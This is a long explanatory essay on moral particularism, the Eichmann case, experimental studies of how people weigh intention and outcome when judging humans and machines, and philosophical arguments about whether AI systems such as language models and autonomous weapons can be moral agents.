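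Aristotle thought particular cases "do not fall under any art or precept", so people have to consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. Ross partly agreed. He listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and relieving distress, that always count in favour of an act, but he thought no formula ranks them. If I have promised to meet a friend and pass a road accident on the way, I have to judge which duty matters more in that case.

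McDowell went further in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), arguing that any set of rules meant to capture a virtuous person's outlook, however carefully written, would sometimes seem wrong to that person when applied mechanically. He drew on Wittgenstein to argue that a moral outlook can still be consistent without a formula behind it. Even when we continue a series by adding 2, no mental mechanism guarantees that we continue correctly, and we rely on a shared sense of what counts as continuing in the same way.

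Jonathan Dancy rejected even Ross's claim that certain features always count in the same direction. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he held that a fact that supports an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. If I have borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it, but Dancy thought I may have no such reason if I learn that you stole it from the library. He concluded that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls them "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

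Another motive for this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history without finding any that command wide agreement. This is weak evidence, because philosophers haven't agreed that there are no such principles either.

Defenders of principles have a good answer to the library book example, which is to refine the rule. If the rule is that people should return what they borrow to its rightful owner, the stolen book is no longer an exception. Väyrynen points out in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that most people already accept that familiar principles need refining to deal with exceptions, such as the permission to hurt someone in self-defence. Dancy would look for another counterexample, but we could try to refine the rule again, and a counterexample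 to a simple rule doesn't show that every complicated rule would fail.

Frank Jackson, who devised the case of the doctor and the three drugs, gave a different answer with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with each other. The three argued that right acts must therefore have something in common which people learn to recognise, even if nobody can state it. Most of us recognise grammatical sentences without being able to write down a grammar. A follower of McDowell would reply that what right acts have in common may be visible only to someone who already shares a moral outlook. The number series gives this reply some support, because the examples alone never determine how to go on, but it doesn't show that the pattern can't be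 stated.

This dispute matters to how reliably someone can do right by following rules. If McDowell and Dancy are correct, even the most conscientious rule-follower will sometimes meet a case that his rules get wrong, and he will need judgement to recognise it. But even if a perfect rulebook led the clerk to give the right change every time, he would deserve no credit, since he would still be doing it because the rulebook required it.

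### Eichmann

Reliability also depends on who writes the rules. Adolf Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews from across Europe to the death camps. An Israeli court tried him in 1961. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt attended part of the trial, and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a man who talked in clichés and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view. She called him thoughtless, not stupid, and wrote of the "banality of evil".

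Eichmann told his interrogator that he had lived by Kant's moral teaching, and when a judge questioned him, he gave a roughly correct version of Kant's test. He admitted that he had stopped living by it once he was carrying out the murder of the Jews. Arendt thought he had instead kept to a distorted version, which replaced Kant's law for every rational being with the law of the land, which was Hitler's will. He had made a few exceptions, including one for a half-Jewish cousin, and had confessed them to his superiors as faults.

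Eichmann was, in a way, the reverse of Huck, who also felt guilty about breaking his society's rules but broke them to help Jim. On Arendt's account, Eichmann's sense of duty overcame whatever doubts he had. She did not excuse him, and she thought the court was right to hang him. He was able to judge what he was doing, so his failure to do so was no defence.

Historians have disputed much of this portrait. In his 2004 biography, David Cesarani pointed out that Arendt was absent for much of Eichmann's testimony. He described Eichmann as a man who had come to embrace genocide. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on long conversations that Eichmann recorded with Nazi sympathisers in Argentina in the 1950s, of which Arendt had seen only a small part. In them, Eichmann denied that he had merely taken orders and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. Stangneth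 argues that the dull bureaucrat in the courtroom was largely a performance. Christopher Browning thinks that Arendt's idea fits many of those who took part in the Holocaust, but not Eichmann.

Arendt's defenders reply that by "thoughtless" she meant unable to see things from another person's standpoint, and that a fanatic can be thoughtless in that sense. This may justify her use of the word, but Eichmann still didn't follow rules without moral judgement, because he had made a monstrous judgement of his own.

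Raul Hilberg, a historian of the Holocaust, found that the German railways billed the SS at passenger rates for the people it deported, with a group discount and half price for young children. An official didn't need to hate Jews to work out these fares, though some who did the work were no doubt committed Nazis. He could look up the number of passengers and the distance, and apply the usual tariff.

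### Whether the clerk acts morally

The clerk's conduct seems open to moral assessment even though he makes no moral judgement. The railway official made none either when he applied the tariff, and if he knew where the trains were going, we blame him for failing to judge. If that failure can make a person's conduct immoral, it can't also exempt his conduct from moral assessment. The view that a moral act requires moral judgement therefore fits the vending machine, but it is hard to accept about a person.

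Ross and Hills would say that the clerk does the right thing but that his act has no moral worth. This seems correct as long as he would round the change down just as readily. This view also lets us criticise him for never asking whether the shop's rule is fair, even on days when the rule gives the right result.

Aristotle's remarks about learning suggest that some people who can't yet judge for themselves still act morally to a lesser degree. The assistant is a good candidate, since she asked her friend because she wanted to treat the child properly. The clerk could be another if he had once considered whether the shop treated its customers honestly, decided that it did, and followed the till from then on. He would still be reading a number off a display, but he would deserve some credit for choosing a rule he had reason to think was fair, and he would have a reason to stop following it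 if he learned it wasn't.

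## How people weigh intention and outcome in judging humans and machines

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would say about examples involving bombers, doctors and shopkeepers. Psychologists have tested what people say by giving them short stories that differ in one respect, such as what the agent wanted or whether anyone got hurt. More recently, they have used the same stories with robots and computer programs as the agents.

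### Wanting, expecting and causing harm

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) separately varied whether an agent wanted to cause harm, expected to cause it, and actually caused it. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds one of the pieces. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand, or thinks nobody will get hurt. Then either the metal burns her partner, or her partner happens to let go in time.

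These choices give eight versions of the story. Cushman did the same with seven other stories, and each participant read one version of each. Participants answered only one kind of question, such as how wrong the agent's behaviour was or how much blame she deserved, and 160 people answered each kind. Cushman then worked out how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained. (Interactions between the factors and random error account for the rest.)

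| What people judged | Agent expected harm | Agent wanted harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People judged wrongness and permissibility almost entirely by what the agent believed and wanted, but they also considered the harm when they assigned blame or punishment. People react in roughly the same way to Nagel's two negligent drivers.

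When judging permissibility, the participants were closer to consequentialists who look at an act's expected results than to those who look at its actual results. They partly disagreed with Thomson and Scanlon, because what Jenny wanted affected whether they thought her behaviour was permissible. But this doesn't test the principle of double effect, because burning her partner's hand does no good that could justify it. Kamm allows that a bad intention can make a wrong act worse, and could say that Jenny's desire made hers worse.

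Kamm's point doesn't cover the versions in which Jenny wants to burn her partner but is sure that she won't. Cushman found no significant interaction between wanting harm and expecting it, so Jenny's desire seems to have counted against her in those versions too. Many participants would presumably also condemn the greedy nephew who sends his uncle out in a storm. But Cushman himself thinks that someone who serves a cake hoping it is poisoned, without the slightest belief that it is, has done nothing wrong.

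In another experiment, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. People blamed agents like Jenny less in this version than when nobody got hurt, although Jenny did the same thing and burned nobody in either case. Their judgements of wrongness changed much less.

Cushman explains this by suggesting that people judge through two processes at once. In the first, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the second, they start from an action and consider the agent's state of mind. When the partner picks up the other piece of metal, people using the first process find a different cause and clear Jenny. When nobody gets hurt, there is no harm to trace, so they rely on the second process and blame her for what she was trying to do.

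*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research and discusses another reason why people blame unlucky agents more. When something goes badly wrong, people infer that the agent must have been careless. Kneer and Machery (2019) found that this inference explains part of the effect, but that people still punished worse results more harshly after the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. Ignoring the harm also seems to take effort. People doing a distracting second task can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but they judge the accident more harshly than people who can concentrate.

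According to Kupfer and colleagues, praise usually depends less on intention than blame does. People excuse someone for a harm he couldn't control, but they don't similarly withhold praise for a benefit he couldn't control. They do praise someone more for helping out of altruism than for selfish reasons, as Kant thought they should.

People can also judge an act separately from the person who does it. In a 2013 experiment, participants thought badly of someone who *wanted* to kill one person to save others, even when they thought killing the person was right. This is weak evidence against Thomson's suggestion that people believe in double effect because they confuse the two kinds of judgement.

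### The chairman who didn't care

These experiments are based on the assumption that people first decide what an agent intended and then judge her for it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found evidence that people's moral judgments also influence what they think an agent intended. He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each person one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the program *helps* the environment.

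In the first story, 82 per cent of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but in the second, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. The chairman had the same attitude to the side effect in both stories, so people seem to have called the harm intentional because it was bad.

Knobe got a similar result when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order sent them into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he did that intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good.

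In effect, these people used "intentionally" as Bentham did for bad side effects and as most philosophers today do for good ones. That is awkward for defenders of double effect who rely on ordinary language to decide what an agent intends. Chappell, for example, relies on our shared understanding of actions to show that a terror bomber intends his victims' deaths. But if most people think the lieutenant intentionally exposed his men, they may also think that a tactical bomber intentionally kills the children next door. The comparison is imperfect because both of Knobe's characters say they don't care, whereas a tactical bomber may regret the deaths.

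Knobe cautioned that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" about what is really intentional. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted his finding about how people use the word "intentionally", as Knobe noted in a later reply, but doubted how much it tells us about the concept. People may worry that denying the chairman harmed the environment intentionally would seem to excuse him, so they might say "intentionally" to express blame, without believing that he aimed at the harm.

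### Ten societies

Most of this evidence comes from large industrialised societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people elsewhere also take an agent's reasons into account, using the same method in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a rural area in Ukraine. Participants judged people who had hit someone, poisoned something, stolen or broken a food taboo.

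Barrett and colleagues found that the weight people gave to intentions varied substantially between societies, and that in some cases intentions made no difference. They concluded that the pattern in industrialised societies may reflect "relatively recently culturally evolved norms" rather than a built-in feature of human moral judgement.

People in societies that give intention little weight in judging some acts may still understand the difference between an accident and a deliberate wrong. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The punishment may fall on innocent people, and the whole community is responsible for repairing the damage.

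Astuti and Bloch found that the people they studied understand the role of intention well, both in incest and in other kinds of wrongdoing, though an outsider might conclude that intention doesn't matter to them. When they think about incest, they consider both who is to blame and the more disturbing question of what it would mean for their society. When asked to rate how bad the act was, they may be answering the second question.

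People in Western countries also judge some things by their results alone. Under strict liability laws, for instance, a court can hold a company liable for a harm without asking what anyone there intended. Societies may therefore differ partly in which wrongs they judge this way.

### A formula for wrongness

If people sometimes ignore the intentions of other humans, they might do so more often with machines. In 2015, Bertram Malle and his colleagues told people about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone switched it to a side rail, where it would kill one. People blamed a human repairman for switching the train and a repair robot for *not* switching it.

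In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) repeated this experiment with 200 people and found a slight difference in the same direction, which wasn't statistically significant. In their own, much broader research, they presented dozens of stories to 5,904 people in the United States, randomly assigning each person to read about the actions of either a human or a machine. The stories were about car accidents, biased hiring, plagiarism, surveillance and someone cleaning with an old national flag.

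Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People tended to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to a human, but a moderate amount to a machine. So they were more willing to excuse a human than a machine for an accident. They also judged machines more harshly than humans for causing physical harm, but humans more harshly for treating others unfairly.

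To make the claim about intentions and outcomes precise, they fitted what they call a "moral function". Let W be how wrong people think an action is, H how harmful they think it is, and I how intentional they think it is, all on scales from 0 to 1. Then

W = c + B₁H + B₂I + B₃(H × I)

where c is a constant. B₁ measures how much harm adds to wrongness when there is no intention, and B₂ measures how much intention adds when there is no harm. The last term is an interaction. If B₃ is positive, harm makes an action seem worse the more intentional it is, by B₁ + B₃I for each unit of harm.

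Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the same formula to the answers of 625 people in the United Kingdom. They got W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226(H × I) for humans and W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158(H × I) for machines. The table shows their predictions for four extreme cases.

| Case | Predicted wrongness, human | Predicted wrongness, machine |
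|---|---|---|
| No harm, no intention | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Intended but harmless (H = 0, I = 1) | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Severe and intended (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People judge humans and machines most differently for severe accidents. When severe harm is intended, they judge the two almost equally. Both intention and outcome affect how people judge humans and machines, so it is an exaggeration to say that they judge humans by intentions and machines by outcomes.

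The formula also describes judgements of humans better than judgements of machines. Harm and intention together explain 51 per cent of the variation in how wrong people thought the human's actions were, but only 27 per cent for the machine's. Participants rated harm, intention and wrongness themselves, so thinking an action was wrong may have led some of them to rate it as more harmful or intentional, as seems to have happened with Knobe's participants.

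### Machines that seem to have minds

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people judge machines differently because they think machines have different minds. Psychologists often distinguish two aspects of mind. *Agency* is the ability to plan and act, and *experience* is the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. They then judged what Alice did in nine stories. In one, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian.

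People judged machines more like humans when they thought the machines had more agency. For a severe accident, the fitted formulas predict a wrongness of 0.58 for a machine with low agency, 0.41 for one with high agency, and 0.37 for a human. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the formulas for humans and machines differed by an average of 0.068 when agency was low and 0.030 when it was high. Experience had no effect that held up in both of the researchers' statistical models.

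The participants' ratings of agency covered whether Alice could restrain herself and tell right from wrong. This suggests an explanation that doesn't assume people apply a consequentialist theory to machines. We excuse a person's accident because she didn't intend it, but a lack of intent hardly excuses a machine that we think can't intend anything. When researchers ask how morally wrong such a machine's action was, people may just report how bad the result was, as they might if asked the same question about a shark.

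Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked more directly what people think a machine knows and wants. They told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of twelve versions of the story. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". He either knew about the pollution or did not, and either a dry season left many people seriously ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody got sick.

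Participants thought that Jarvis acted wrongly only if he knew about the pollution. It made little difference whether he was a human, a company or a robot, or whether anyone fell ill. Participants also attributed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the human. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, so they offered more cautious wordings, such as "had information". Participants didn't prefer these for the robot any more than for the human.

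The results for blame were less clear. Participants generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Hidalgo and colleagues' claim about outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when a robot causes serious harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. This is plausible, but the effect was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't know. With about 43 people reading each story, the effect could easily be due to chance.

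### More conflicting results

In later studies, participants have judged the other people involved as well as the machine. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, including one in which a photo app labels Black people as gorillas. The participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it more of the responsibility and the company less. But the shares had to add up to 100, so giving more to the AI meant giving less to another party.

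In one of Joo's experiments, some participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who likes hiking and has a dog. This made them think that it had more of a mind, and across the experiments, perceiving a mind in an AI made people more likely to blame it. In the first study, perceived experience predicted the AI's responsibility at least as well as perceived agency did. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but Joo asked how much responsibility the AI deserved, while they asked whether people weighed harm and intention in the same way for machines and humans.

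Other researchers find that people apply the same standard to humans and machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

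In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado told 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. Participants blamed AI and human therapists equally, however much empathy the therapist had shown. When the therapist showed little empathy, they blamed the human much more than the person who had trained him, but they blamed the AI and its developer about equally. Although participants blamed the two therapists equally, they thought the human could foresee the harm better than the AI could, unless the therapist had been very empathetic.

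Qiao and colleagues also note that earlier research was mixed. People often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers, but in a study of plane crashes they blamed the humans more. The scenarios used in the studies probably explain some of the disagreement. People can excuse the human but not the machine when the scenario is an accident, but it is harder to excuse someone who clearly breaks a rule.

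The wording of the story also affects these judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments similar to Knobe's. When the stories described what the agent was thinking, people held both robots and humans more responsible for bad results than for good ones. When the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people attributed more intention and praise for good results than for bad ones, again for both robots and humans. Because the researchers made both changes, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from removing the descriptions. Still, the difference suggests that Knobe's finding depends partly on the chairman saying he doesn't care.

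The conflict probably has other causes too. Cushman showed that people judge wrongness differently from blame even when the agent is human, so researchers who ask different questions about machines shouldn't expect the same results. A story that mentions a developer or a company gives people someone other than the machine to blame. The studies by Stuart and Kneer and by Meier and colleagues used machines that made their own decisions, which may have encouraged people to treat them like humans. A study that finds no significant difference between humans and machines may also have missed a small one.

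### Intuitions as evidence

Some of these intuitions look more stable than others. In both Cushman's experiments and Stuart and Kneer's, whether the agent expected the harm had by far the largest effect on how wrong people thought the act was, and this was true for humans, companies and robots. But how much people blame a machine seems to depend on the wording, the kind of accident and who else is in the story. Barrett and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that even the more stable pattern holds everywhere.

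This matters to philosophers who, like McMahan, argue from our firmest moral beliefs. If people held one of those beliefs only when they were distracted, or only when a story used a particular phrase, that belief would be a poor reason to accept a moral principle. Researchers can use experiments to detect such influences, which a philosopher usually can't do by thinking about her own reaction to a case.

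Experiments can't tell us whether a stable intuition is correct. Thomson could accept every number in Cushman's table and still say that the people who counted Jenny's desire against the permissibility of her act were mistaken. We would need an argument about permissibility to show that she is wrong. Stuart and Kneer similarly accept that people may be wrong to blame machines, but they point out that a widespread mistake could still have legal consequences. Asking people how they react to a story about a robot also can't tell us whether machines have intentions.

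Even a very consistent intuition may be a bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study in which strongly partisan Americans learned that someone had broken a rule by accident or for a good reason. Learning this lowered their blame by a smaller amount if the person supported the other party. Other researchers have found a similar bias in how people judge political opponents' intentions, but nobody would conclude that an accident is worse when an opponent causes it.

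## Whether an AI system can be a moral agent

Stuart and Kneer's participants thought a farm robot acted wrongly when it knowingly polluted the groundwater. Whether they were right depends on what moral agency requires and whether the robot meets those requirements. Some philosophers set a standard low enough for many existing programs to meet. Others hold that a moral agent must be able to feel. Jen Semler accepts a demanding standard but argues that a machine without feelings could in principle meet it.

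### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to discuss the good and harm that software does without first settling whether it has a mind. On their definition, an agent has three features:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

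A vending machine is interactive because it releases change when given a coin, but it never alters how it counts. Suppose the shop replaces it with a program that runs the till, reorders stock overnight and revises its own pricing rules after each day's sales. This program seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

Whether a pricing program is adaptable depends on how we describe it. Floridi and Sanders call the set of features an observer attends to a "level of abstraction". A customer sees the program's pricing rules change from week to week, while an engineer reading the code may see one fixed procedure for revising prices. The program is therefore adaptable at the customer's level but not at the engineer's. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent also depends on the level.

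They define moral agents by adding a threshold to their account of agents. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the shop's program, we could subtract what it pays each customer from what it owes them, and set the threshold at zero. The program would then be good if it never paid anyone too little, and evil if it short-changed a child by a penny even once.

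The threshold isn't meant to measure blame, so even the fair shopkeeper with the faulty till is evil by this test. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it is the source of that result, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The program can therefore be accountable for the child's loss without having intended anything. Animals and organisations can be moral agents in the same sense. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* restates this idea of a "mind-less morality".

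The definition is useful in practice because when software harms people, somebody has to find the source and stop it without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Engineers already do this with faulty brakes without calling the brakes moral agents. But a program that changes its own rules needs closer supervision than brakes do, so a name for such programs is useful. "Moral agent" is a confusing choice because to most people it suggests that blame is appropriate.

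Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a similar complaint. She thinks morality is about evaluation, so it makes no sense to call something a moral agent without holding it responsible for what it does. She adds that a tornado can also operate without human help. But a tornado can't change the rules by which it moves, so it is not a counterexample to the whole definition.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

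Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes several grades of ethical agent.

| Kind | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | It does good or harm, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that helps its owner keep appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safety or honesty | A cash machine that pays out the right sum |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical considerations and works out what to do when they conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
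| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

The vending machine is an implicit ethical agent. Moor thinks researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, which would act from ethical principles as well as according to them. He imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. He would test its competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of people who make such decisions well.

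Moor doesn't think a machine needs consciousness for this. A chess program isn't conscious, but it receives information about the game, processes it well and makes good moves. He also suggests that a robot without empathy could use a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them. In 2009 he thought computers' lack of common sense was the most serious obstacle. That obstacle looks smaller now that language models can answer many everyday questions that earlier programs couldn't.

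The chess comparison doesn't fully support Moor's argument. A winning move wins whether or not the player understands it, but Aristotle pointed out that someone can do a just act without doing it justly. A machine that processes information well might reliably do the right thing and still deserve no credit for it. Véliz goes further and claims that any explicit ethical agent would also have to be a full one. In her view, nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being able to feel.

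### Accountability, pride and pain

Kenneth Einar Himma takes moral agency to mean being accountable for one's behaviour under moral standards, which includes being open to blame. It requires the capacity to choose one's acts freely. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. A moral agent must also know right from wrong, which takes more than memorising rules. Someone who accepts that murder is wrong but can't see that this bears on firing a gun at a person's head doesn't know right from wrong in the relevant sense.

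None of this mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it is reasonable to assume that these capacities presuppose it. He says praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This is a good reason not to praise a machine without feelings, but a weaker reason to deny that it could deserve praise. Semler replies that if we praise people to make them happy, praising such a machine would be out of place, but the machine could still be praiseworthy.

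Véliz explains more fully why feeling matters. In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human but has no conscious experience. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends exactly as people do, but without feeling pleasure, pain or guilt. She thinks present algorithms resemble moral zombies in a limited way. Algorithms help decide who gets a job or goes to jail, and there is no good evidence that they feel anything. She admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but says the same is true of rocks.

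Véliz's main claim is that only beings that feel can value anything, and only beings that value something can act for moral reasons. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the woman's difficulty triggers an instruction in the robot but doesn't give it a reason to help. The robot can't want to relieve her aching arms, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She thinks a moral agent must have some experience of pain and pleasure, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

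Véliz also argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm to change its goal. Some American for-profit colleges use algorithms to find poor people who might pay for an expensive degree of little value. The algorithms don't consider whether this is wrong, and they can't quit for more ethical work. This was true of the algorithms she had in mind in 2021, but it is less clearly true of language models, which may refuse a request or change their answer when a user gives them a reason.

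Her view of zombies doesn't depend on this point. By definition, a moral zombie does whatever a person would do, so it would listen to arguments and might resign in protest. If it still isn't a moral agent, this must be because it feels nothing.

### Weapons that follow the rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology couldn't remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out one of them as a short argument:

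1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that programmers give robots step-by-step instructions. For the second, they rely on McDowell and Dancy, who denied that any set of rules could replace moral judgement.

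Philosophical Disquisitions answers that this overlooks machine learning. A programmer can give a machine a method for finding patterns in many cases and let it arrive at principles that nobody wrote down. Another possibility is to copy the workings of a human brain in a computer. The point about learning has become more important since 2015, because language models learn from examples rather than a list of moral principles.

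The objection fails on either meaning of "codifiable". If it means that people could write the principles down, the second premise may be true, but the first is false of a system that learns. A trained system is a finite set of numbers with a procedure for using them, so whatever it does is codifiable in a weaker sense, which requires only that some procedure give the right answers, whether or not anyone could state it as a set of principles. McDowell's argument doesn't show that moral judgement is uncodifiable in this weaker sense, and for all we know a human brain also works by such a procedure.

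Learned systems still face a related problem. Véliz imagines a programmer who doesn't want a machine to make people suffer, and so tells it not to make them cry. The machine then won't vaccinate children, because the injections make them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but the machine will still be avoiding tears, which are only a sign of suffering. Training it on examples may not help, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A system trained to recognise cruelty might learn only what the people who labelled the examples tended to call cruel. But children also learn from a limited number of examples, so this is a reason to test learned systems on unfamiliar cases, not proof that they can't exercise moral judgement.

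The other objection is that an autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons, even if it always does what a good soldier would do. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection, but they think the objection would still be a reason not to use the weapon.

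Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules of war but is not moved by the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about an army with a policy of recruiting sociopaths. But part of this unease may come from fear of what such soldiers would do when nobody was watching. That would be a worry about reliability, the kind of objection Purves and colleagues wanted to avoid.

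Apart from the worry about reliability, the objection depends on the old dispute about intention. Thomson and Scanlon would say that the killer's reasons don't affect whether killing an enemy soldier is permissible, so a machine's lack of reasons is no objection to using it. Defenders of double effect need not object either, because they condemn the terror bomber for having a bad intention, and the machine has none. Purves and colleagues need the stronger claim that whoever decides to kill must have a *good* reason in mind.

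This claim has a strange implication for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, without selecting anyone. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would select its victims without moral reasons, so Purves and colleagues think it faces a serious objection that the ordinary mine doesn't. They accept that sparing the children counts heavily in its favor. Still, it is hard to believe that being able to tell them apart makes the mine worse in any important respect.

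### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they can't commit themselves to anything. A woman who promises to repay a loan understands the promise as her own and can recognise if she has broken it. A man who hits someone during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment, and we don't ordinarily blame him.

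Keshet thinks commitment requires "intrinsic intentionality". A state has this if it is about something for the agent itself, and not only because someone else interprets it that way. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, while a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is just broken. In Keshet's view, a language model's answers are like the thermometer's reading, because they get their meaning from the people who read them.

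A language model writes by repeatedly selecting a token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token *i* a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose someone asks whether to keep a child's change, and the only possible answers are "no", with a score of 2, and "yes", with a score of 1. If T is 1, the probability of "no" is about 73 per cent. If T is 0.5, it rises to about 88 per cent, and as T approaches zero, it approaches 100 per cent.

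Keshet is surely right that drawing an answer at random isn't making a choice. A clerk who tossed a coin to decide whether to cheat a customer would not be freer than one who thought about it. But users can also make the model take the highest-scoring token every time, and this doesn't seem to make it more or less responsible. Whether it is responsible depends on how it produces the scores.

According to Keshet, the scores reflect only statistical patterns in text. He says models learn to predict the next token in human writing, and that sampling plays no part in training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, a now widely used method in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way learn from the results of their own answers as well as from human writing, though this doesn't prove that they understand anything.

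Keshet's argument also has a gap. A neuroscientist could describe a person's decision in terms of cells and chemicals, without mentioning reasons, and the person might still have decided for a good reason. Similarly, a statistical description of a language model doesn't show that it can't respond to reasons. Keshet answers that the right functional organisation isn't enough unless the system's states are meaningful *to the system*. But that is what his opponents dispute, and the statistical description doesn't settle it.

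His best evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defend breaking one in another, and be unable to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. People also contradict themselves, but we can usually hold them to what they said. Experiments are needed to show how far we can do the same with language models.

### Building a moral agent that feels nothing

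Semler imagines engineers asking a group of philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, so it will never have subjective experiences. It can still store information and use it in reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could have the four capacities it would need to act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

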